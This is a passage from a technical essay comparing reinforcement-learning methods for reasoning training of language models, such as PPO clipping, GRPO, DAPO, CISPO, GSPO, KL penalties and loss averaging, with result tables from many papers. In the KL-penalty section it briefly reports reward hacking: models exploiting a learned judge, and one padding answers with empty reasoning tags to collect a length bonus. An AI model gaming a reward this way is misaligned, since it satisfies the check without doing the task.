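The original PPO paper also offered an alternative to clipping, a penalty for divergence between the old and new models. Colletti and Holzinger prove that clipping has the same gradient as a penalty whose strength is zero except in the two "no push" cases, where it is just large enough to cancel the push.

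### One update per batch

If a team makes only one update with each batch, the model being updated is still the one that generated the answers. Every ratio is then exactly 1 if the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, so clipping has no effect at any value of $\varepsilon$. The gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is $\rho_t A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which at $\rho_t = 1$ is $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the same gradient as in REINFORCE with a baseline.

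A team without PPO's objective could therefore avoid the problem by sampling 512 answers, updating once and sampling again. In R1-Zero's case this would not have required more answers, because DeepSeek used each one only once. But hardware would have sat idle at the end of every small batch while the longest answers finished. Clipping saves this time, but reasoning training is possible without it.

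### Asymmetric clipping and entropy collapse

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the usual upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 is no longer pushed up once it passes 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. An unusual step that led to a correct answer can therefore gain at most a fraction of a percentage point within one batch, while a common step can become nearly certain. The tokens that hit the upper limit in DAPO's runs did have low probabilities, below 0.2 on average.

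On this account, the result is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain. In the team's first PPO and GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly, and the answers to some prompts became almost identical. When the answers to a prompt are identical, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

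DAPO's remedy, called clip-higher, is to set the two limits separately. It raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening that one would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. With the new limit, entropy stays higher in DAPO's training curves, and the samples are more varied.

The higher limit lets a rare token grow only modestly faster. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. If it gained the maximum in every batch, it would reach a probability of 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. Both are far fewer than R1-Zero's 650 batches, so the old limit delays a rare token without excluding it. However, the token could disappear in the meantime, because it appears in few answers while more common tokens can grow freely.

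Clip-higher added 2 points on the 2024 AIME when the DAPO team introduced it, but removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14 points. Other methods also help against entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) started from GRPO with no protection against the collapse and tested three countermeasures, including clip-higher and a bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target. All three helped to some degree.

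### DeepSeek's clipping range

DeepSeek had already loosened clipping further. In its author contributions, *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with "a large PPO clipping strategy" that improved GRPO. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, it gives $\varepsilon$ as 10, fifty times the usual value. It lists no clipping range for R1-Zero.

If the limit applies to each token's ratio, as in ordinary GRPO, the upper limit is 11. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.11 within one batch, and tokens that start above about 0.09 cannot reach the limit. The lower limit is −9, which has no effect because a ratio cannot be negative. The method is then close to REINFORCE with a ratio weight on each token, plus a limit that matters only in extreme cases.

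DeepSeek warns that a lower value for the clipping range removes the gradient from many tokens and makes the model worse, while a higher one may cause instability. The range mattered mainly because the customary setting was too narrow. This may also help explain why DAPO's plain GRPO run, which used the customary range, scored only 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek reported 47% with the same base model. The two runs probably differed in other ways.

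### CISPO, or REINFORCE with a capped weight

The Chinese company MiniMax had a more serious problem with clipping. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to bring out long reasoning in early experiments with the company's new model architecture, and attributes this mainly to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose sharply in the first of the 16 updates on each batch, and clipping then excluded them from the rest, so most of their training signal was lost. DAPO's looser limit did not help enough.

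MiniMax's replacement is clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO). Start from REINFORCE with the correction for old answers. Each token contributes

$$\rho_t\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

to the gradient, where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the token's probability given everything before it. CISPO puts a cap $c$ on the weight:

$$\min(\rho_t,\, c)\, A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

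The method's other details, such as GRPO's advantages and an average over all the tokens in the group, also appear in other algorithms. The published formula also allows a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax did not use one for M1. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets this limit to zero, which has the same effect.

PPO and CISPO give a token the same gradient inside the clipping range but differ outside it. Suppose a token's ratio has reached 3 and the cap is 2. PPO gives the token a weight of 0 if its advantage is positive and 3 if its advantage is negative. CISPO gives it a weight of 2 in both cases. Under CISPO, every token keeps some gradient and none can have an extreme weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO as a return to a REINFORCE-style formula.

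MiniMax also compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional model, where CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many training steps. The failure on the new architecture matters more here because GRPO did not work. But the solution was to remove a feature that PPO had added in 2017 and return to something closer to the 1992 method, so the failure does not show that reasoning training had to wait for a new invention.

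### GSPO, with one ratio per answer

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, object to the token ratios themselves. They argue that a ratio corrects for old data only when averaged over many samples, but training draws just one token at each position of an answer, so the individual ratios mostly add noise, which accumulates over long answers. They report that large GRPO runs can collapse, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings often fails to recover the run.

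Their algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), gives the whole answer a single ratio:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO applies PPO's clipping rule to $s$ and therefore keeps or drops each answer as a whole. All tokens in a kept answer have equal weight.

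The team set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. The limits are much tighter because an average over many tokens moves much less than a single token does. At $s = 1.0004$, a complete 1,000-token answer has become about 1.5 times as probable, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times. Because of the root, $s$ is not the exact importance-sampling correction, so GSPO is another approximation rather than the correct version of GRPO.

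In the team's experiments, with four updates per batch, GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped a share of tokens roughly a hundred times as large. This seems to conflict with MiniMax's finding that clipping is harmful. A possible explanation is that GRPO removes the rare words at turning points and keeps the rest of the answer, whereas GSPO drops complete answers and so doesn't remove rare words disproportionately.

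The team's model was a mixture of experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts (groups of weights) that the model chose for the same answer had changed. Token ratios then fluctuated for reasons unrelated to learning, and GRPO did not train properly. The team had earlier solved this by recording which experts were active during sampling and reusing them when computing the ratios. This procedure uses extra memory and communication time, and GSPO works without it. GRPO was therefore usable on such models before GSPO existed, and DeepSeek had trained R1, a much larger mixture of experts, with GRPO and very loose clipping.

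### An experiment without clipping

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the ratio and the clipping from GRPO. The resulting method, RGRA (REINFORCE with group relative advantage), keeps GRPO's advantages and its penalty for drifting from the original model. They also tried REINFORCE on the raw rewards, a version of GRPO that ignores answers with negative advantages, and RAFT, which imitates only the best answer to each prompt.

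They trained three small models that already followed instructions: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The training problems were 1,800 from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. These are average scores on five English-language mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
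| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA (no ratio or clipping) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for Llama before training, but the five scores in that row average 17.2.)

RGRA did at least as well as GRPO on all three models, but the differences are too small to show that RGRA is better. On one of the five benchmarks, each question is worth 2.5 points, so a single question can shift the average by half a point.

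Carrino and colleagues also conclude that learning from wrong answers is indispensable. The evidence is strong for the smallest model. Without negative advantages, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps, and it finished below its starting score. "Indispensable" is too strong for the benchmark scores of the two larger models, since the larger Qwen model lost only 1.6 points and Llama 0.3. Still, there is little sign that wrong answers can safely be ignored. Both models' answers gradually got shorter, and their rewards stopped improving. On a number puzzle called Countdown, models trained only on successes gave answers without any reasoning, while those trained with GRPO or RGRA tried an approach, rejected it and tried another.

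The experiment provides little evidence about whether long runs with 16 updates per batch need clipping. One pass through the training problems, with eight answers to each, produces 14,400 answers, while R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. Answers had at most 512 tokens, compared with R1-Zero's 32,768 and later 65,536, and the experiment trained only about a tenth as many parameters as each model contains. The listed settings don't include GRPO's clipping range or the number of updates per batch. If there was one update per batch, GRPO and RGRA were the same algorithm apart from rounding errors, so the experiment could not have shown a difference between them. The experiment does show that short runs on small models don't need clipping, which is relevant to what researchers could have tried early on.

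### Stale answers and mismatched software

Clipping matters when the answers come from an earlier version of the model. Yao and colleagues asked whether the ratio weights or the clipping makes such answers usable. They began with a single update that aims to maximize the reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the current model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales, so the reward minus $\tau$ times the change in log-probability is the same for every answer. One gradient step towards making this quantity equal within a group of answers is exactly REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline. The step uses no ratio, and its derivation makes no assumption about which model wrote the answers.

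This justifies one small step on old answers, but many steps on the same batch can still go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and they make up 1%, 50% and 49% of a batch. The average reward is 0.46. The push on each answer is its share of the batch times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.0054 for the best answer and 0.22 for the second best. If training continues on this batch, the second-best answer comes to dominate. A limit on the total change halts this until the model has written new answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that clipping matters much more than the ratio weights, and that teams can often widen the range far beyond the usual values without losing stability, which is consistent with DeepSeek's choice.

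Old answers are hard to avoid in some systems. A lab may run sampling and training at the same time but at different speeds, or reuse answers from earlier in the run because generating new ones takes a lot of compute.

Software can cause a similar mismatch even when the answers are new. Laboratories usually sample with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they round differently and so give tokens slightly different probabilities. In MiniMax-M1's training, the differences were large enough to stop the reward from rising. The team traced most of the error to the model's output layer. Computing that layer at higher precision raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99, and training then worked.

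Clipping may not detect such a mismatch, because teams usually recompute the old probabilities with the training program before the first update, as Zheng and colleagues describe. The ratios then start at exactly 1, even though the answers came from a slightly different distribution. If a team uses the sampling program's own probabilities instead, the ratios reflect the mismatch, and a clip or cap can limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch better than GRPO, because a ratio for the whole answer is less sensitive to errors in individual tokens. MiniMax did not encounter the precision problem in smaller models with a conventional architecture, the kind a team attempting reasoning training for the first time would most likely have used.

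## KL penalties, loss averaging and the filtering of prompts

Clipping limits how far the model can move within one batch. GRPO also has a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a fixed reference model over the whole run. DAPO and Dr. GRPO drop this penalty and change how GRPO averages the loss over tokens. DAPO also replaces prompts that provide no training signal.

### What the KL penalty is for

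The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were improbable under the reference. In the toy problem, if the reference chooses A half the time, a policy that chooses A 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.19, and one that always chooses A has a divergence of 0.69.

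Developers adopted the KL penalty when they trained models on human preferences, where the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements of sample answers. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only for text like its training data. If the policy drifts too far, it can produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike.

The KL penalty may not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a learned judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against such a judge with five values of the KL coefficient β, from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every setting, which the paper notes is consistent with a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues.

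A program that compares a final answer with the known one is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text, so drift does not make it less reliable. A model can still exploit an exact check that measures the wrong thing. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that earned a length bonus by adding empty reasoning tags. But when the reward is only for a correct answer, the original reason for the KL penalty mostly no longer applies.

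The penalty also has costs. The reference model takes up memory, and every answer has to be run through it to obtain the probabilities. This is cheaper than a critic of the same size because nobody trains the reference. The other cost is that the model has less freedom to change. As in Yao and colleagues' derivation, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. With a reward of 1 or 0, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Take a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time:

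| β | Factor on the odds | Best possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty would therefore stop reasoning training from achieving much, but a weak one leaves plenty of room.

Another reason to keep a weak penalty, even when the check is exact, is that it can preserve variety among correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward does not determine which correct answers the model should give. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 3% of the time and by another 1% of the time. Without a penalty, a policy that always uses the first method earns the full reward, and so does any mixture of the two. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model's mixture of correct answers, in this case 75% and 25%.

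### Training with and without the penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. Its run did well without the penalty, as did Open-Reasoner-Zero. These runs show that the penalty is unnecessary, but not that removing it helps, because DAPO's step-by-step results do not test this change separately.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH with different values of β, using RLOO and fresh answers. Lower values gave higher scores with both of the versions of the penalty that were stable.

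They also found a flaw in GRPO's version. For each sampled token, GRPO adds to the loss

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The average of this quantity is the KL divergence, but the average of its gradient is not the gradient of the divergence, because the calculation ignores how changing the weights changes which tokens the model samples. In the toy problem, with the policy at 0.8 and the reference at 0.5, the correct pull back towards the reference is 0.22, while GRPO's is 0.30. Earlier work on human preferences usually subtracted the penalty from the reward instead, which gives the correct gradient if the estimate is the plain log-ratio. GRPO's change to the penalty, if anything, made results worse. At β = 0.05, the older method scored about 6% higher than GRPO's on mathematics with the Qwen model, and 19% higher on college science questions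 (both relative to GRPO's score).

The case for keeping a KL penalty is stronger when the model learns from answers written by earlier versions of itself. Shah and colleagues also ran sampling and training at the same time, so the model trained on such answers. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and a weight of only 0.005 stabilized them. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that training on visual-spatial problems easily collapsed without a penalty and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model trained on images and text learned reasoning faster without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks.

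NVIDIA's programme of prolonged reinforcement learning is the longest of these experiments to keep the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The penalty had a weight of 0.0001 and was one of the three measures that the team found helpful against entropy collapse. The team argues that dropping the penalty makes sense for a base model, which has to change a lot during training, but that its own model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was worth keeping the model close to its starting point.

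With a fixed reference, the penalty grew during training until it dominated the loss and the model nearly stopped changing. The team therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, which returned the divergence to zero and let the model keep changing. When the team extended the first stage of training without a reset, the score on programming problems dropped sharply. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, so it is unclear which change helped. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference periodically, but does so to stop a reward for brevity from making the model give up reasoning.

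Removing the KL penalty only means setting its coefficient β to zero, so it cannot have required a discovery, though knowing that this was safe may have. A team in 2022 would probably have started from software built for training on human preferences, with the penalty switched on and a good reason to leave it on. Leaving it on would not have stopped reasoning training from working, since GRPO includes the penalty and DeepSeek trained R1 with it.

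### Averaging over tokens

An answer consists of many tokens, and each contributes a term to the loss. If answer $i$ has $n_i$ tokens whose terms add up to $\ell_i$, GRPO's loss for a group of $G$ answers is

$$\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{\ell_G}{n_G}\right) \Big/ \, G$$

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group. Every answer therefore has the same total weight, and each token in a long answer has less weight than one in a short answer. DAPO divides the sum of all token losses by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length.

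Suppose two wrong answers to the same prompt have 200 and 2,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Leaving the correct answers out of the averages, and using 4,000 as Dr. GRPO's constant, the three rules give:

| Rule | Push on each token, short answer | Push on each token, long answer | Total push, short answer | Total push, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0025 | −0.00025 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
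| DAPO | −0.00045 | −0.00045 | −0.09 | −0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.000125 | −0.000125 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

The policy gradient of an answer is the sum over its tokens, not divided by length, so the last two rows have the right proportions. GRPO lowers the probability of each token in the long answer only a tenth as strongly as in the short one, so a model can reduce the penalty per token on a wrong answer by making it longer. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones, whose tokens are each reinforced more strongly.

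Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging rule may have caused some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek R1-Zero's answers, which many readers took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. In their experiment, answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly levelled off, but not under Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same tendency in a supervised method, which produced longer answers when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right ones alone.

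*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers length bias minor in GRPO, because the opposing effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, which applies clipping to whole answers.

*DAPO* says it uses its own averaging rule because GRPO learns too little from good long answers and punishes long stretches of gibberish and repetition too lightly. The change raised the AIME score by only 1 point, but the paper says it also made training more stable and kept the growth in answer length under control.

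Weighting every token equally has a side effect that *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. If half the answers are wrong and these are twice as long as the correct ones, the total push against wrong answers is twice the push towards correct ones. The exact policy gradient has this property too, so it does not bias the average update, though it may make individual updates less stable. The paper's alternative averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers of that kind.

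They compared the three rules in 500-step runs, keeping the rest of DAPO the same. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, at the best point in the run and at the end:

| Model and training problems | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
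| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

The best scores within each row are less than 1.5 points apart, and whether GRPO's rule beats DAPO's depends on the model and the problems. The final scores differ more, by up to about 3 points, but every run had declined from its peak by then and could have been stopped earlier.

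Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, some of which were older than GRPO. PPO's published formula does not divide by the length of the answer, but the code did. They suspect that programmers carried this division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Dr. GRPO's correction makes the code match PPO's formula, which was published in 2017.

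### Prompts that teach nothing

With a pass rate of $p$ and $G$ independent answers, the probability that all are right or all are wrong, which leaves GRPO with no signal, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The probability of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is therefore:

| Pass rate | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |
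| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% | 75% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |

A prompt is useful to GRPO only if its sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. R1-Zero sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per update. At a pass rate of 30%, almost every prompt would have been useful. At 0.1%, there would have been only about one useful prompt every two updates.

A critic does not avoid this problem. On a prompt that the model almost never solves, an accurate critic predicts a reward near zero, so the advantages of wrong answers are near zero too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the length of the expected gradient is at most

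$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. When σ approaches zero, so does the gradient, however poor the answers are. They showed that the same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

The bound falls fairly slowly. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and reducing the pass rate from 50% to 0.1% lowers the bound by a factor of six. The actual gradient can fall much faster, and in the toy problem it falls by a factor of 250.

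Razin and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from 2019 and 2020, with seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. Training briefly on example answers first helped, because the model then produced some better outputs for reinforcement learning to build on. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for all of them.

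The result applies to any method that follows the policy gradient, including GRPO, although the tasks studied were not reasoning tasks. A team that tried reasoning training on a model with very low pass rates would have needed easier problems, example solutions or a better model, and the first two were available in 2023.

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong can also harm training if the reward has other components. Suppose all sixteen answers are wrong, but eight earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.005 here, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as large as for a problem solved half the time. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can reward wrong answers for being brief, and uses right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

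### Dynamic sampling

DAPO handles these prompts with dynamic sampling. It samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. Without a KL penalty, the discarded groups would not have affected the direction of the update, so the benefit comes from the groups that replace them.

Dynamic sampling is most useful late in training. *DAPO* shows that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during its run, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. If half the prompts are useless, dynamic sampling must generate twice as many answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions about this extra generation. *DAPO* found that it made little difference to total training time, because a few very long answers determined how long each round took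 and the model needed fewer updates. *Scaling Up RL* also found that scores improved faster with dynamic sampling.

Dynamic sampling would have helped much less with a weak model. Filling DAPO's batch of 512 prompts would require trying about 3,400 at a pass rate of 1%, and about 32,000 at 0.1%. The method only selects useful prompts from those already in the dataset. A team could get a similar effect by using a larger batch throughout.

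### From plain GRPO to DAPO

The DAPO team added its changes one after another and reported the score on the 2024 AIME at each stage. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, which scored close to zero before training:

| Recipe | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off at the length limit | 36% | +6 |
| Loosen the upper clipping limit | 38% | +2 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41% | +3 |
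| Give every token equal weight | 42% | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | +8 |

Two of these changes concern answers that are too long. Plain GRPO treated an answer as wrong if it hit the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The first change leaves such answers out of the update. The second adds a penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the maximum length of 20,480. Together they account for 9 of the 20 points, and neither alters the policy-gradient method.

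The 20-point difference in the table is good evidence that the complete recipe beats the team's version of plain GRPO. The table is much weaker evidence about the individual changes, because each figure depends on what had already been added and could have been different in another order. For instance, when the VAPO team removed equal token weights from its own recipe, the score fell by 7 points, compared with the 1-point difference in the table.

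The scores seem to come from a single training run per row. The team sampled 32 answers to each problem, which makes the score of a given model fairly precise, but scores could still differ if the team repeated the training. *DAPO* itself warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome. Gains of 1 to 3 points, less than the 3.3 points each exam problem is worth, may well be noise. The 8-point gain from dynamic sampling is harder to dismiss, though it too rests on one comparison.

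The top row matters most for the question of timing. Plain GRPO took the model from almost 0% to 30%, three-fifths of the final score, so the team would have seen that reasoning training worked even without the refinements.

### Training on correct answers alone

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* to find out how much of GRPO is needed. Their version of RAFT trains the model on all its correct answers, as if a person had written them, and ignores the wrong ones. RAFT dates from 2023, and STaR, a similar method, from 2022.

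They trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four answers to each problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They tuned the settings separately for every method. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. They left out the 2024 AIME because its results were too noisy:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
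| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with ratios and clipping) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without uniform groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement, and RAFT++ achieved 99%. RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but its progress slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. This suggests that training on wrong answers helps preserve variety. A looser upper clipping limit reduced the problem for the Llama model. These results are much better for RAFT than those of Carrino and colleagues, whose smallest model collapsed when trained only on successes, so the method may need a reasonably good starting model.

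Xiong and colleagues then investigated why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE. Their rewards were +1 and −1, so without a baseline, a prompt with four wrong answers makes all four less likely without showing the model what to write instead. Such prompts are common early in training. At a pass rate of 13%, the Llama model's starting average on the benchmarks, 57% of groups of four would be entirely wrong. Removing these groups from REINFORCE improved the Llama model's training reward the most. Neither removing groups with only correct answers nor dividing by the standard deviation helped much. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from discarding prompts with only wrong answers, which it does automatically because their advantages are zero.

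The explanation doesn't fit all of their results. Subtracting the group's mean reward also makes every advantage zero on such prompts, yet doing so didn't improve REINFORCE. Decugis and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting the group mean raised scores on programming problems by 8 points. Since the test of individual components used only one 3-billion-parameter model, it remains uncertain why GRPO performed better.

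GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE was 2.4 points on one model and 4.2 on the other, whereas training with any of the methods roughly doubled the starting scores. Using only methods from 2022 and 2023, a team could have raised the same Qwen model's average score from 24 to more than 50 by sampling answers, checking them and training the model to imitate the correct ones.

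## Replications with plain PPO and REINFORCE

Many of the comparisons so far were short runs that stopped well below DeepSeek's scores. A more demanding test is to train a model with an older algorithm for a complete run and see whether it does as well as it would with GRPO. Several teams did this in 2025, and one had used PPO with verifiable rewards before DeepSeek-R1 appeared.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero

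Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. The two models finished almost level:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (GRPO) | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (PPO) | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |

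MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions from GPQA. PPO leads by a third of a problem on the AIME, three problems on MATH-500 and one question on GPQA Diamond, so the result is best considered a tie.

The team set λ and the discount factor to 1 and the clipping range to 0.2. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, with no bonus for using the tags properly. The team used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. For each batch, the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 answers. The team then made one update to the policy and twelve to the critic.

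With one update per batch, PPO's clipping has no effect, and at λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline. The run is therefore evidence about what is essentially REINFORCE, an older algorithm than PPO, with the advantages rescaled across the batch.

Hu and colleagues also say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their steps were very large. They took 1,200 steps with 8,192 answers each, or 9.8 million answers in total. If DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, as it did for R1-Zero, ten times as many steps would have used about 6.1 million answers. The PPO run may well have used more computing power than the GRPO run.

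The two runs probably also used different training problems. Hu and colleagues assembled about 129,000 problems. After 1,100 steps, they picked out some 13,000 that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and they used only these for the last 100 steps. The result shows that PPO can reach the same level as GRPO, but it doesn't show which would perform better with everything else equal.

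The team used the same approach on smaller models from the same family:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 15.6% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% | 55.5% |

Scores on the 2024 AIME ranged from 1% to 48% with the same algorithm. PPO and GRPO differed by about one point on the largest model.

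Hu and colleagues also tested several of their choices separately:

- **λ.** At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. At 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and the length of the answers became unstable.
- **KL penalty.** The 7B model did best without one. Both ways of applying it, in the reward and in the loss, slowed training.
- **Updates per batch.** One update gave higher rewards than several updates on the same answers.
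- **Training problems.** With only the 7,500 training problems from MATH, the model soon stopped improving. It did better with a larger set of 57,000.

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, some of which improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so tests on another model family are useful. The team repeated the tests of λ and the KL penalty on a Llama 3.1 model already trained on examples of long reasoning. Again, λ = 1 without a KL penalty in the loss was the most stable combination and gave the best final result.

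### PPO with verifiable rewards before DeepSeek-R1

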